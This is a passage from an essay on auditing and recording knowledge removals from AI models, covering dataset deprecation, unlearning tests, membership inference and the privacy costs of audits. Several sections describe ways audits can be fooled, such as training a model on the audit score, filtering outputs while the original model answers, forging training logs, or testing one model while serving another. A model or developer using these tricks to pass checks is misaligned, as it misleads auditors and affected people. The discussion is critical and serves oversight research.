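Archivists once used "provenance" to mean little more than keeping one creator's papers together and in their original order. They have since widened it to include everyone who shaped the papers, including later owners, editors and archivists themselves. By the same reasoning, a developer's account of a removal is partial, because the developer also chose what to remove. Copyright holders have a stake in the removal, but so do people the text describes and people who ask the model about it. Even with a standard form, someone with training and time has to interpret and question the entries, and a company can easily cut that job.

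### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

The case for better records was also practical. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021) studied six well-known datasets that their creators had deprecated, meaning withdrawn or cut back. All six had attracted outside criticism.

Microsoft deleted MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of faces, from its website in April 2019, after an investigation found that some of the "celebrities" were private people who had not consented. The dataset's page gave no explanation, though Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that "the research challenge is over". Less than two months later, someone uploaded a copy to a file-sharing site, and researchers later used the data hundreds of times in published papers.

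The other cases varied widely:

- Duke University found that the creators of Duke MTMC, a video dataset for tracking people, had broken research-ethics rules. The dataset vanished from its website, and the lead author's apology appeared in the student newspaper.
- The website of MegaFace, another face dataset, explained that the project had met its goals and that upkeep would be a burden. This explanation seems to have appeared shortly after a *New York Times* investigation suggested that the dataset might break an Illinois privacy law.
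- The web address of HRT Transgender, a dataset of links to YouTube videos, returned an error.
- The creators of ImageNet removed over 600,000 images in categories they judged "potentially offensive", but uncut versions still circulate.
- The creators of Tiny Images published a letter admitting that it contained slurs and offensive pictures. They asked people to stop using it and to delete their copies.

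A candid notice lets later users and reviewers find out that the creators withdrew a dataset and why, but it does not guarantee that people will stop using the dataset. Researchers still use Tiny Images, which had by far the most candid notice. Luccioni and colleagues assume that most people who use withdrawn datasets do so in good faith, because the datasets' status is so hard to discover. The official reasons for withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M and MegaFace did not address the criticism that had come just before. Such omissions are hard to challenge when nobody has to record a reason at the time of withdrawal.

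### What a withdrawal notice would contain

Luccioni and colleagues propose a standard report with six fields. They illustrate it with FaceFeels, an invented dataset of six million faces that a research lab scraped from the internet to train emotion detectors.

- *Reasons.* The creators explain the risks, who faces them and over what period. The FaceFeels lab cites the way it collected the photographs, doubts about whether faces reliably reveal emotion, and possible harm from later uses. It concedes that the withdrawal will have commercial and scholarly costs.
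- *Execution and mitigation plan.* This covers how access will end, how the creators will announce it, and which derived datasets may have to go too. The lab emails everyone who applied to download FaceFeels. It also asks another site with a copy to remove it within 30 days and post a notice in its place.
- *Appeal mechanism.* People who object need a contact, a clear process and a timely answer with reasons. FaceFeels users have 30 days to appeal, and the lab replies within 15.
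- *Timeline.* The creators leave enough time for people to understand the decision and appeal, unless continuing harm calls for speed.
- *Post-deprecation protocol.* A withdrawn dataset may still matter as legal evidence or as a historical record. The lab keeps one complete copy for approved researchers who study fairness or audit existing systems, and nobody may use it to train face or emotion recognition.
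- *Publication check.* Conferences require authors to confirm that they have not used withdrawn datasets, or that they have followed the protocol for access.

The report would replace the dataset at a permanent identifier, such as the DOIs journals use for articles. A major conference or professional body would keep a central register. When Luccioni and colleagues wrote, only about 3% of computer-vision datasets had a DOI. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends a similar page with the report and the dataset's original description.

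The appeal field is the weakest. In the example, the lab hears appeals against its own decision and accepts them only "in limited cases with a strong justification". Luccioni and colleagues also let creators be vague about legal reasons, because a full account might amount to admitting liability. Those may be the reasons outsiders most want to see.

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, address part of this problem for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. They propose letting government agencies, industry panels or public-interest groups deprecate a flawed benchmark without its creators' involvement. Independent experts would sit on a review board, and an appellant could propose withdrawing only part of the test. The deprecation notice would also explain how to interpret previously published results.

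These ideas have spread further in guidance than in practice. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) recommends the same six fields. *Managing Retractions and their Afterlife*, which covers research datasets in general, describes formal retraction as "rarely implemented".

### From datasets to models

Withdrawing a dataset does not change the models already trained on it, and a company can keep using those models without leaving a citation for outsiders to follow. *Memory Undone* (Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to the models themselves. It uses "forgetting" for every process that makes something unavailable in a data system, from deleting a file to unlearning to never collecting the data. Forgetting can be deliberate or accidental, brief or lasting, reversible or permanent, and can concern one person or a whole population.

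Makovska and colleagues describe forgetting as "never neutral but an act of governance", because the same technique can protect people or silence them. Unlearning could remove a private person's details, or perhaps propaganda that had flooded the training data. It could also remove the perspective of a group that the data barely included. They want forgetting to be "intentional, transparent, and accountable", but their paper is a short outline for a talk and does not specify what a developer would have to record. *Unlearning in LLMs* likewise calls for standard reporting practices to connect unlearning research with auditing.

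Archival instruments could fill that gap, and parts of them already exist for other purposes. Microsoft's template *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts* requires a note of what an organisation deleted, when, and who deleted it, but it covers paperwork about AI governance, and the note need be kept for only a year. RIMPA, an Australian association of records managers, recommends in *Responsible Use of AI in Archives* (2025) that archives keep "paradata", an account of why, how and by whom an AI tool was used, and with what results. In *Memory Without Origin* (2026), Lo, who heads the University of Virginia's libraries, calls for a log of the archival materials that enter a model's training.

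The table pairs a records office's instruments with possible equivalents for a model. As of December 2026, no developer appears to publish a set of records like this.

| Instrument | Equivalent for a model | Proposed or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Retention schedule | A list of the classes of knowledge the developer removes or blocks, the method for each, and the date of the next review | Inferred; Jo and Gebru propose written collection policies for datasets |
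| Disposal authority | The person or board that approved the removal, and the rule or request behind it | Inferred; San Joaquin and colleagues propose independent review boards for benchmarks |
| Log entry | The target, method, date and person responsible, the checkpoints before and after, and test results | Inferred; Microsoft's template covers what, when and by whom, for governance files |
| Provenance record | The sources and dates of the training data, the filters, and every later edit in order | Proposed for training data by Desai and colleagues and, for archival material, by Lo; the history of edits is inferred |
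| Retention justification | Why the developer removed the knowledge or declined to, and why it keeps an older checkpoint | Proposed for datasets by Luccioni and colleagues; inferred for models |

An invented log entry for a model with removable modules might read: "Virology module deleted from checkpoint 41 on March 3, 2026, under removal class B-2 (methods for enhancing pathogens); approved by the safety board. Virology test score fell from 61% to 34%, general biology from 70% to 66%. Checkpoint 41 kept for vetted researchers. Next review March 2027." A biology teacher who gets poor answers about vaccines would learn from this entry that the cause may be deliberate, that the developer knew of some damage to general biology, and which board to write to, while nobody could use the entry to enhance a pathogen. The teacher would still have to trust the developer not to quietly rewrite the log,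 unless a cryptographic code ties each entry to the one before.

A board of this kind also has dangers. Jo and Gebru concede that selective collecting concentrates power in archivists and can let political pressure set the agenda. But they argue that several people at several levels are still a better check than one engineer working alone.

The schedule could also be machine-readable. The National Archives already publishes its general schedules as a data file, according to MetaArchivist's blog essay *The Two Machines*. The file lists what happens to each class of records, its retention period and the event that starts that period, so that office software can carry out the decisions. The essay also notes that only about one to three per cent of US federal records are permanent, and that an AI system built on an archive will treat these records as the whole past unless it also has evidence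 of what officials chose to destroy.

### Weights are not discrete records

A developer who changes a model's weights cannot be as certain of what was removed, or that it is gone, as a clerk who logs the destruction of two boxes. Edits can change facts they were not meant to change, and filters catch harmless text. Lo argues that the chain of custody breaks when a document enters the weights, because current methods for tracing an answer back to particular training documents give only probabilities. Without knowing exactly what a model learned from a document, nobody can list exactly what the model lost.

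Archives authorise destruction by class and do not list every item they destroy. MetaArchivist, answering a reader, called documenting every destroyed item an "impossible burden" and treated the authority for the destruction and the reasons for it as the primary evidence. A developer can record the authority and reasons for a removal, along with its intended target, the method and the checkpoints before and after. Lo thinks a log of what went into training is achievable with current technology.

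This answers much of the objection, but the record is weaker than a certificate of destruction. It would show that a developer tried to remove something and how the model then performed on tests the developer chose, but not that the knowledge was gone.

Deciding which changes belong in the log is harder, and none of the proposals above settles it. Every round of training alters the weights and may erode some knowledge by accident, so a log of every loss would be too long to be useful. A log of only deliberate removals would miss side effects, which were the worst effects of the C4 word list. A developer with something to hide could also call a removal a routine quality filter, much as the FBI used coloured paper to keep memos out of its permanent files. One workable rule might be to log any change aimed at a particular subject, group or viewpoint, and to test general filters for uneven effects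 before using them.

### A developer is not a public office

The Federal Records Act binds only government agencies. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memorandum from the US National Archives, treats models that an agency writes, or pays a contractor to write, as likely federal records, along with commercial products that the agency has modified so much that their code is unique. The agency needs an approved schedule before it can dispose of any of these records. ChatGPT and Gemini as sold are not records. The memorandum covers the disposal of records but does not discuss removing knowledge from a model that stays in use, even if the model is the government's own.

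Private developers could adopt archival practices without a legal mandate, since much archival practice rests on professional norms instead of statutes. Many archives are private, and Jo and Gebru note that archivists who break their code of ethics can lose their professional membership. Luccioni and colleagues write that if a company voluntarily and publicly commits to their framework, the US Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can generally enforce that commitment under laws against deceptive practices.

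Companies may have their own reasons to keep such records. *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that developers do not retrain a model when someone asks them to erase personal data it has already learned from. No regulator has tested this position in enforcement, so the article advises that "the scaffolding around it matters more than the position itself". A company that writes down why it will not retrain has in effect written a retention justification.

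A developer could still object that a newspaper does not owe readers a list of the stories it dropped. But a newspaper's back issues do not change, and readers can compare them with a rival's. A developer can change a model without changing its name, and users can compare the new version with the old one only if the developer still offers both. This reply is much stronger for a model that millions of people consult than for one with a few hundred users, so a duty to log should probably depend on how widely the model is used.

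### The source usually survives

A novel that a developer makes a model forget is still in the library, whereas the information in a file is lost when an office burns the only copy. Desai and colleagues point to an exception, since a dataset scraped from the web may hold the only surviving copy of a page that its owner later changed or deleted. This is a good reason to preserve datasets but a poor reason to keep knowledge in a model's weights, because no historian could reliably recover the page from them.

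The two American court cases suggest a better answer, since the judges in both wanted officials to consider whether the surviving copies were good enough. A developer could state in the log where the public can still find the material, and others could then check. This matters because a surviving book helps only people who know to look for it, and a model's fluent answer gives readers no sign that something is missing.

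The objection does give developers good reason not to copy the whole archival system. Records offices need permission before they destroy anything because nobody can undo a mistake. A developer who keeps the earlier checkpoint could remove dangerous knowledge at once, publish the log entry soon afterwards, and restore the knowledge if a challenge to the removal succeeded. Prior approval makes most sense for steps that would make restoration impossible, such as deleting the last checkpoint from before a removal or the only copy of a training dataset.

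## The case for judging a removal by testing the model

A developer can write "virology module deleted" in a log without deleting anything, or can delete the module in good faith and be wrong about the effect. An outsider cannot tell from the entry which happened. Archivists could test the FBI's claim about its duplicate files only by pulling the files and comparing them. People who favour testing likewise want evidence from the AI model itself, and would use the paperwork as a guide to where to look.

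*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) states this view most directly. It says that outside auditors "must inspect the internal details of the model" to be sure it has erased private information, and that studying its behaviour from outside is far from adequate. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, gives reasons to distrust the evidence a provider supplies. A model can pass one verification test and fail another, so a provider can publish only the favourable result. The provider can also forge the training logs it offers as proof, by swapping data points in the record without retraining the model.

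Few people, however, want to rely on tests alone. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025), which concerns models that many parties train together without pooling their data, calls for the service provider to supply audit logs, cryptographic proofs and test results for independent auditors to check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to rely more on direct evidence than on company statements, but also to read decision records and interview staff. The disagreement with the archival view is mostly about whether to give more weight to tests or records when the two conflict.

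### How much an auditor gets to see

What a test can establish depends on what access the developer gives the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for safety and security audits of leading AI companies, and these levels are easy to apply to removals as well.

| Level | Access to the model | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | $300,000–600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
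| 2, moderate | Partial access to internals, samples of training logs, all safeguards removable | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the sample |
| 3, high | Full access to weights and training data, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logging, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

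An auditor at level 1 could already turn the filter off and ask the model about virology. If the model answers, the knowledge is still in the weights. Level 2 adds a check that the model under audit is the one customers use. Without that check, a company could submit an unlearned model for testing and keep serving the original. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice, and levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

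Even answers that look honest are weak evidence when the provider controls how the auditor gets them. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) made image classifiers produce outputs like those of an unlearned model while leaving intact the internal computation that produced the original knowledge. The classifiers nearly always passed tests based on outputs. The paper proposes comparing internal signals in the original and unlearned models instead, but this assumes that the software extracts those signals faithfully, so the auditor still has to place some trust in the provider's equipment.

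When auditing a removal, it matters a great deal whether the auditor has the earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from before the change, as well as the released model. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, distinguish an evaluator who sees only the released model's outputs, an authorised auditor who can compare it with the earlier checkpoint, and a "white-box" auditor who can also inspect the weights and the training signals. An ordinary customer can only evaluate outputs. Nobody can make the comparison if the developer has deleted the earlier checkpoint, so this kind of testing depends on a rule requiring developers to keep it.

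### Measuring the gap between two models

In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (November 2026), Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh proposed an audit for a provider who holds both models. They argue that someone who asks for their data to be deleted is owed evidence that it happened, and that researchers had left this out when comparing unlearning methods.

The provider takes a question $x$ and its recorded answer $y$. For each token of the answer, it looks up the probability that the original model $\theta_0$ gives that token and the probability that the unlearned model $\theta_u$ gives it, and subtracts the logarithms. The average over the answer's tokens (the set $A$) is the gap:

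$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\Big[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\theta_u}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Suppose the original model gave every token of an answer a probability of 0.9. If the answer belongs to the forget set and unlearning lowers this to 0.01, the gap is 4.5. If the answer belongs to the retain set and the probability falls only to 0.85, the gap is about 0.06. A successful removal should produce large gaps on the forget set and gaps near zero on the retain set.

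Tiwary and colleagues use AUROC, a standard statistic, to measure how well the gap separates the two sets. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen forget text has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retain text. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. They treat a method as auditable if its AUROC reaches 0.95.

Researchers tested eleven unlearning methods, mainly on TOFU's invented authors. With a model of 3 billion weights and a tenth of the data to forget, eight methods scored 0.988 or higher. The other three scored 0.755, 0.695 and, for plain gradient ascent, 0.543. The researchers also graded each method on three other measures, which were how much the model forgot, how much it retained, and whether an outsider could tell from its answers that something had been removed. No method did well on all four measures.

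A high audit score shows that the provider changed the model more on one set of texts than on another, but not that the model forgot those texts or still performs adequately on the rest. Gradient ascent scored 0.983 when used to make a larger model forget just two authors, yet the model's answers about those authors still contained nearly three-quarters of the distinctive words and numbers in the correct answers. Gradient difference scored the maximum 1.000 on the 3-billion-weight model, which afterwards reproduced only about a quarter of such details on the material it was supposed to keep.

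The choice of statistic can also change the result. Tiwary and colleagues compute the log-probability gap and three other measures of how far the two models differ. For each method, model size and forget set, they report whichever measure separates the sets best. In one comparison, gradient difference scored 1.0 on three of the measures and 0.0 on the fourth, which ranked every pair the wrong way round. Picking the best measure is defensible when researchers want to know whether any signal exists, but a provider reporting on its own removals should have to name the measure before it sees the scores.

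### Training on the audit score

For methods that fail the audit, Tiwary and colleagues offer a remedy called GapWiden. The provider trains the unlearned model further, minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\max(0,\;6-G)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[h(g)\big]$$

The first term averages over the forget set and penalises any answer whose gap $G$ is below 6. At a gap of 6, the geometric mean probability of the answer's tokens is about a four-hundredth of what it was before unlearning. The second term averages a penalty $h$ over the retain set, where $h$ grows as $g$, the gap on a single token, moves away from zero in either direction.

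After this training, the three weak methods all scored 1.000. But the larger gap made the model's answers on forgotten subjects look odder, and so made it easier for an outsider to work out what somebody had asked to delete. GapVeil, the other half of the remedy, hides the oddness when the model answers a user:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. Both models score the draft. If its gap is below a threshold, the user gets it.
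3. If not, the original model writes another draft, with the content words of the rejected one blocked.
4. After three redrafts without success, the user gets the draft with the smallest gap.

The combination looks very good on TOFU. When the largest model had to forget a tenth of the data, the average audit score across the eleven methods rose from 0.944 to 0.997, and the score for retained knowledge rose from 0.631 to 0.955. But on a benchmark of news articles, where the forget set is as large as the retain set and overlaps with it, the retained score fell from 0.569 to 0.380 because the sampler also rejected harmless answers.

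The remedy has serious weaknesses as evidence for an outsider. The provider trains on the same statistic it reports. Tiwary and colleagues say so openly and regard this as the point of the method, because it lets a provider build in auditability. But a test result is informative only if it could have come out differently. When eight passes through the data were not enough to clear the threshold, they trained in further rounds of eight. An auditor who saw only the final score would learn just that the provider had kept training until the model passed.

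The other weakness is that the original model writes every answer. GapWiden does change the unlearned model's weights and lower the probability of the old answers, but the deployed system uses that model only to check drafts. Hu and colleagues point out that methods which adjust how a system picks its words, and leave the original model in place, do not truly remove the target information. GapVeil fits that description and is close to an output filter. A log entry of "unlearned, audit score 1.00" would refer to a model that never writes to a user.

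Some of the sample outputs illustrate this. When asked whether the books of an invented author, Kalkidan Abera, were used in education, the original model answered that several health-science courses used them. The protected system replied that her works were "widely used as textbook materials", which is much the same fact. When asked about Hina Ameen, an invented geologist and author, the original model named the university where she taught, but the protected system said she was not tied to any educational institution. If she were a real person who had requested deletion, the provider would have responded by publishing a falsehood about her.

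None of this counts against measuring the gap. An independent auditor with both checkpoints could fix a measure beforehand, compute the gap on a method that nobody had trained to pass, and then confirm that the unlearned model is answering customers. That would be decent evidence that a targeted change took place.

### Checking the test before the model

A good score on a flawed test is no evidence that a removal worked, and Gulati and Wunder show how easily a standard test can be flawed. They study membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers often compare the deleted texts with texts the model has never seen. If the test cannot tell the two groups apart (an AUROC near 0.5), they conclude that the model has forgotten the deleted texts. This assumes that, after a genuine deletion, the model would respond to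 the deleted texts just as it does to the unseen ones, and people rarely check that assumption.

Gulati and Wunder used exact retraining to check whether a test was sound. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller dataset. Each run used 1,000 texts, 200 of them in the forget set. They then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting model without those 200. The retrained model cannot have learned anything from the forget set during fine-tuning, so a sound test should find nothing. If the test's average AUROC over three runs fell outside the range 0.45 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, they rejected the test and drew no conclusion from it about any unlearning method.

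Each text's score was its loss under the model being tested divided by its loss under the starting model, which allows for some texts being harder to predict than others. On ArxivMIA, a set of scientific abstracts, the results for the retrained models were 0.474 and 0.473, and the test passed. On BookMIA, a set of book passages, the results were 0.122 for Llama and 0.257 for Qwen. A result far below 0.5 is as bad as one far above it, because both mean that the test can tell the groups apart. An auditor who trusted this test would have accused a developer of failing to delete data that its model had never been fine-tuned on.

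The fault was in the comparison group. BookMIA's labels mark whether a model probably saw a book during its original training. The forget set came from books the models had probably seen, and the comparison texts came from books they probably had not, so the test was partly detecting a difference between two groups of books. Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison texts with 300 unused passages from the same pool as the forget set, and Qwen's score moved from 0.257 to 0.523, inside the band. They made this change after seeing the failure and tried it on only one of the two models, so it does not prove that BookMIA always misleads. A quick check of the starting model would not have caught the problem, because the original comparison scored 0.460 before fine-tuning, which looked acceptable.

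### Three ways to fail

Once the test is valid, an unlearned model still has to do more than pass it. A model that somebody has wrecked also cannot tell deleted texts from unseen ones. Gulati and Wunder therefore require the same checkpoint to meet all of these conditions:

- *Membership.* The AUROC for the forget set against the comparison texts is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- *Targeted shift.* The loss on the forget set moves at least half as far as exact retraining moved it, and the loss on the retain set moves by no more than a fifth of that distance.
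- *Utility.* Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises by no more than 10% on either the retain set or separate test texts.

A run also fails if the training breaks down numerically. Exact retraining met every condition in all three runs on the ArxivMIA abstracts with Llama, the pairing used to judge the methods. Three families of methods that need less compute failed there at every setting tested: a close relative of gradient difference, a method that treats the forgotten text as a dispreferred answer, and one that trains a "student" model to copy the old model on everything except the forget set.

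The pattern of failures supports the joint requirement. At four of the seven strengths in the upper part of the gradient method's range, the average membership score landed in the band, which is usually read as success. But the model was badly damaged at all four, with its perplexity on retained text multiplied by about 13 in the mildest case and by 49 million in the worst. Averages over three runs were also misleading at one gentler setting. They met the conditions for shift and utility, but only one of the three checkpoints met both, and none passed on membership. A developer releases one checkpoint, so it should have to report results for that checkpoint rather than an average.

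Gulati and Wunder also measured how much the loss on the forget set changes when nothing is deleted. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random choices barely changed it, but a routine update with 200 new texts changed it 13% as much as exact retraining did on the abstracts, and 6% as much on the books. An auditor comparing two checkpoints of a commercial model would therefore need the developer's records to know which other updates came between them.

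These results may not fully carry over to the models people use. The experiments used small models with light fine-tuning, and the experimenters knew exactly which texts the models were fine-tuned on. Outsiders don't know which texts a company used in a large model's original training, and retraining such a model to check a test would be enormously expensive. A developer that could afford to retrain could release the retrained model instead. Gulati and Wunder answer that a developer needs only a limited number of retraining runs to validate the test once, and can then apply it to many cheap removals. This works for fine-tuning, but they offer no equivalent for knowledge learned in the original training run, and they say their evidence does not cover it. That knowledge includes most of what a government or a company might want to remove.

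### When removed records are rare

So far the auditor has known which texts the developer meant to remove. If the auditor instead has to pick the removed texts out of a large pile, even a good detector does badly when removals are rare.

Take a detector that catches 90% of removed records and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and suppose there is one removed record for every 100 others. Among 100 removed records and 10,000 others, it flags 90 removed records correctly and 500 others by mistake. Only 90 of the 590 flags are right, or about 15%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of records that were removed, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

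$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

If half the records had been removed, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Researchers usually test on balanced samples like this, so published accuracy can look much better than what an auditor would get. For nine in ten flags to be correct when only one record in 100 has been removed, this detector would need a false-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 5%.

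Gulati and Wunder ran the same calculation on real detectors, using models they had exactly retrained. The two best detectors had near-perfect AUROCs, between 0.9936 and 0.9999, but their projected precision was only 37% to 79% at one removed record per 100 others. One of the two measures how much a text's loss changed between the checkpoints, which is essentially the gap that Tiwary and colleagues use. It took 0.067 seconds per text on a single graphics card, so an auditor could check 10,000 texts in about eleven minutes. Access to both checkpoints is a much bigger obstacle than computing time.

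A removal record would help here even if the auditor doesn't trust it. If a log entry narrows the search to a class of texts, many of which really were removed, the share $\pi$ rises and the same detector becomes far more reliable. If the entry is false, the detector should find little in that class, which would expose the developer's false entry.

### A probe that finds everything

More access to a model does not guarantee a better test. Before a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token into a list of numbers. An auditor with white-box access can add extra lists, called soft tokens, that don't correspond to any word, and adjust them step by step until the model produces a chosen answer. Researchers had used such probes to extract supposedly unlearned facts from models and taken this as proof that the unlearning had failed.

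Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, also used TOFU, and tried the probe on models that had never learned the facts. On Llama 2, extracting an answer took an average of 2.95 soft tokens from a model trained on TOFU's invented authors, between 3.06 and 3.40 after seven unlearning methods, and 3.07 from the untouched model, which had never been trained on them. None of the differences was statistically significant.

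They then asked for strings of random characters, which no model could have memorised. A single soft token was enough to make the model produce 150 characters, and ten soft tokens produced more than 400. The auditor must use the target text to tune the probe, so the probe itself can contain the answer, and output obtained this way is not evidence of what the model knew.

This does not discredit every internal test, since Hu and colleagues recovered supposedly forgotten data without giving their procedure the answers, but it does show that a probe needs a control, just as a membership test does. An auditor should first run the probe on a model known to lack the knowledge, and discard the probe if the result is positive. Chen, Xu and colleagues, though they test models, come close to the archival view. A single training text may have so little influence that a model comes out the same with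 or without it. In that case no measurement of the model could settle whether the developer had removed the text, and they suggest that people might have to rely on verified or attested procedures.

### Who decided, and why

Tiwary and colleagues concede that even retraining from scratch "cannot demonstrate unlearning to an external observer". If a model lacks some piece of knowledge, an observer cannot tell from that alone whether the developer removed it from the model, filtered it out of the training data, or never had it in the data.

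Tests are even less able to show why a developer removed knowledge. Two developers might each weaken their model's knowledge of a drug's side effects, one because a journal retracted the study behind the claims, and the other because the drug's manufacturer, a large customer, asked. If they start from the same model and apply the same method to the same texts, they could end up with identical weights, and every test in this section would then give identical results. To tell the cases apart, an auditor would need the original request, the approval and the name of whoever signed it, and would have to ask the staff involved whether the written reason was the real one.

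## The case for keeping removals confidential

An auditor would most like to read the request behind a removal, but somebody often has good reason to hide it. Suppose an accountant asks a developer to make its model forget his 2009 bankruptcy. A public log entry with his name and the word "bankruptcy" would reveal it to anyone who searched the log. A precise entry about dangerous knowledge could show readers what to look for, and one about a training method could help a competitor. People who make these arguments object to publishing records of removals, but they can agree that developers should keep them.

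### What a model can reveal without a log

A removal can be discovered even if the log is hidden. Some unlearning methods train a model to refuse questions about the forgotten subject, and unusual refusals are noticeable. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, tested three methods on three models and three sets of questions. From the models' text replies alone, they identified the forgotten subject with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. They give the example of a medical assistant trained to stop linking a patient to HIV treatment. If it refuses only questions that combine that patient with that treatment, the refusals reveal the link. However, the researchers started from questions they knew the model had kept, which included the names of the forgotten subjects, and an outsider might not have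 these.

It is much harder to tell what a model has unlearned when it gives plausible wrong answers. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) built 258 unlearned models to see whether someone could work out what each had unlearned, a test they call Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks (FUMA). *FUMA*, an earlier draft of the same paper by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, describes the test in detail. The attacker has to pick out which one of five questions the model has unlearned. When GPT-4 read the models' answers, it chose correctly 22.5% of the time, hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing.

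With full access to the weights, the researchers could measure how much further training on each question would change the model. The unlearned question tended to have an unusually large effect, which let them identify it 99% of the time, and 98% of the time with a thousand candidates. In 30 models that had each unlearned a fact about a public figure, they searched 2,878 possible questions without a shortlist and found the exact one 90% of the time.

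The 99% figure depends on the unlearning having changed only small add-on layers, which the best attack compared with the rest of the network. An attack that averaged over all the layers was right about 41% of the time. Most of the experiments also used a single model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Even so, a developer that releases its weights probably gains little privacy by hiding the log. A developer gains much more if it keeps its weights private and its model answers plausibly, though a plausible wrong answer about a real person is itself harmful.

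### How an audit can expose other people

People other than the one who asks for a deletion are also at risk. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) studies an audit in which neither side trusts the other. The developer may carry out only part of the unlearning, while the auditor follows the rules but also wants to know whose data the model still uses. The auditor can query the model and see its output probabilities, but cannot inspect the weights.

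Write $\alpha$ for the chance that a developer who cheated passes the audit, and $\alpha'$ for the chance that an honest one fails. Let $\beta$ measure how well the auditor can tell whether a particular retained record was in the training data, from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. Tang and colleagues proved that

$$\beta \ge \min(\kappa,1)\,(1-\alpha-\alpha')-\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an error that shrinks as the training set grows. The number $\kappa$ is larger when the retained record affects the model in much the same way as the deleted ones. It is also larger when the developer skipped only a little of the unlearning, because an auditor who can catch such a small shortfall must be able to detect very small influences.

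If a record has $\kappa=0.5$ and an auditor makes each kind of mistake 5% of the time, then $\beta$ is at least about 0.45, so the auditor learns a good deal about someone who never asked for a removal. An auditor who decides by tossing a coin has $\alpha+\alpha'=1$, which eliminates the guaranteed leak but makes the audit worthless. The leak and the audit's value are linked because similar records push the weights in similar directions. A question that exposes what remains of a deleted record also exposes a retained record like it. To choose questions that avoid the leak, the auditor would already have to know whose records the developer had kept. Adding noise to the model's answers doesn't prevent the leak, because the auditor can compensate by asking more questions.

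The risk is very uneven. In the simulations, $\kappa$ was close to zero for most retained records, but a few were badly exposed, especially when the deleted set was small. The proof covers only convex models, a simple kind whose training has a single best solution, and language models are not convex. Tang and colleagues saw the same pattern in neural networks trained on shopping records and small images, but did not prove that it must occur. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes a tiny language model, with 70 million weights, that sorts texts into categories. An attack on that model targeting data beyond the forget set scored about 74% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed records and false alarms.

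Auditors who also hold the earlier checkpoint can learn even more. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that comparing a model before and after a deletion exposes the data that remains. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) had warned that unlearning can expose the deleted texts to reconstruction. Gulati and Wunder point out that two checkpoints can reveal which records a developer deleted, even after the new model no longer shows signs of familiarity with them. An auditor given the earlier checkpoint to verify Marsh's removal could therefore also use it to identify him.

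This is a strong reason to restrict who runs the tests and who sees the raw results. Tiwary and colleagues likewise separate the auditor's access from that of ordinary users. But it is a weak reason to hide that a removal took place, since people don't need to query a model to read the removal's date, its general purpose and the office that approved it.

### Keeping a name in order to forget it

If the developer erased everything about Marsh, including his request, its next model could learn about the bankruptcy again from a fresh copy of the web. Marketing firms have long had the same problem. A firm that deletes a customer's address when she opts out may buy it again in next month's mailing list and write to her. So firms keep the addresses of people they must not contact on a suppression list and check every new mailing against it. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's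 Office, advises firms to do this instead of just deleting the details. California's privacy law lets a business keep a confidential record of deletion requests for limited purposes, such as making sure it does not sell the person's data.

A suppression list should hold as little as possible. A firm can store a hash of each address, a fixed-length code that is easy to compute from the address but impractical to reverse. Hashing alone protects short identifiers poorly. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a thief could hash them all and look for matches. The firm can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation and storing the key elsewhere.

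An AI developer would have to keep more information than a mailing firm does. Newspaper reports about Marsh don't include his email address, and many people share his name. To filter the right articles out of the next training set, the developer might need his name, his town and the subject he wants forgotten. Together, such entries would make a list of the things people most want to hide. Its theft would do real damage, so access to it needs strict limits. But a developer that kept no record at all, citing privacy, could not go on honouring the requests it has accepted.

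### When a detailed entry could be dangerous

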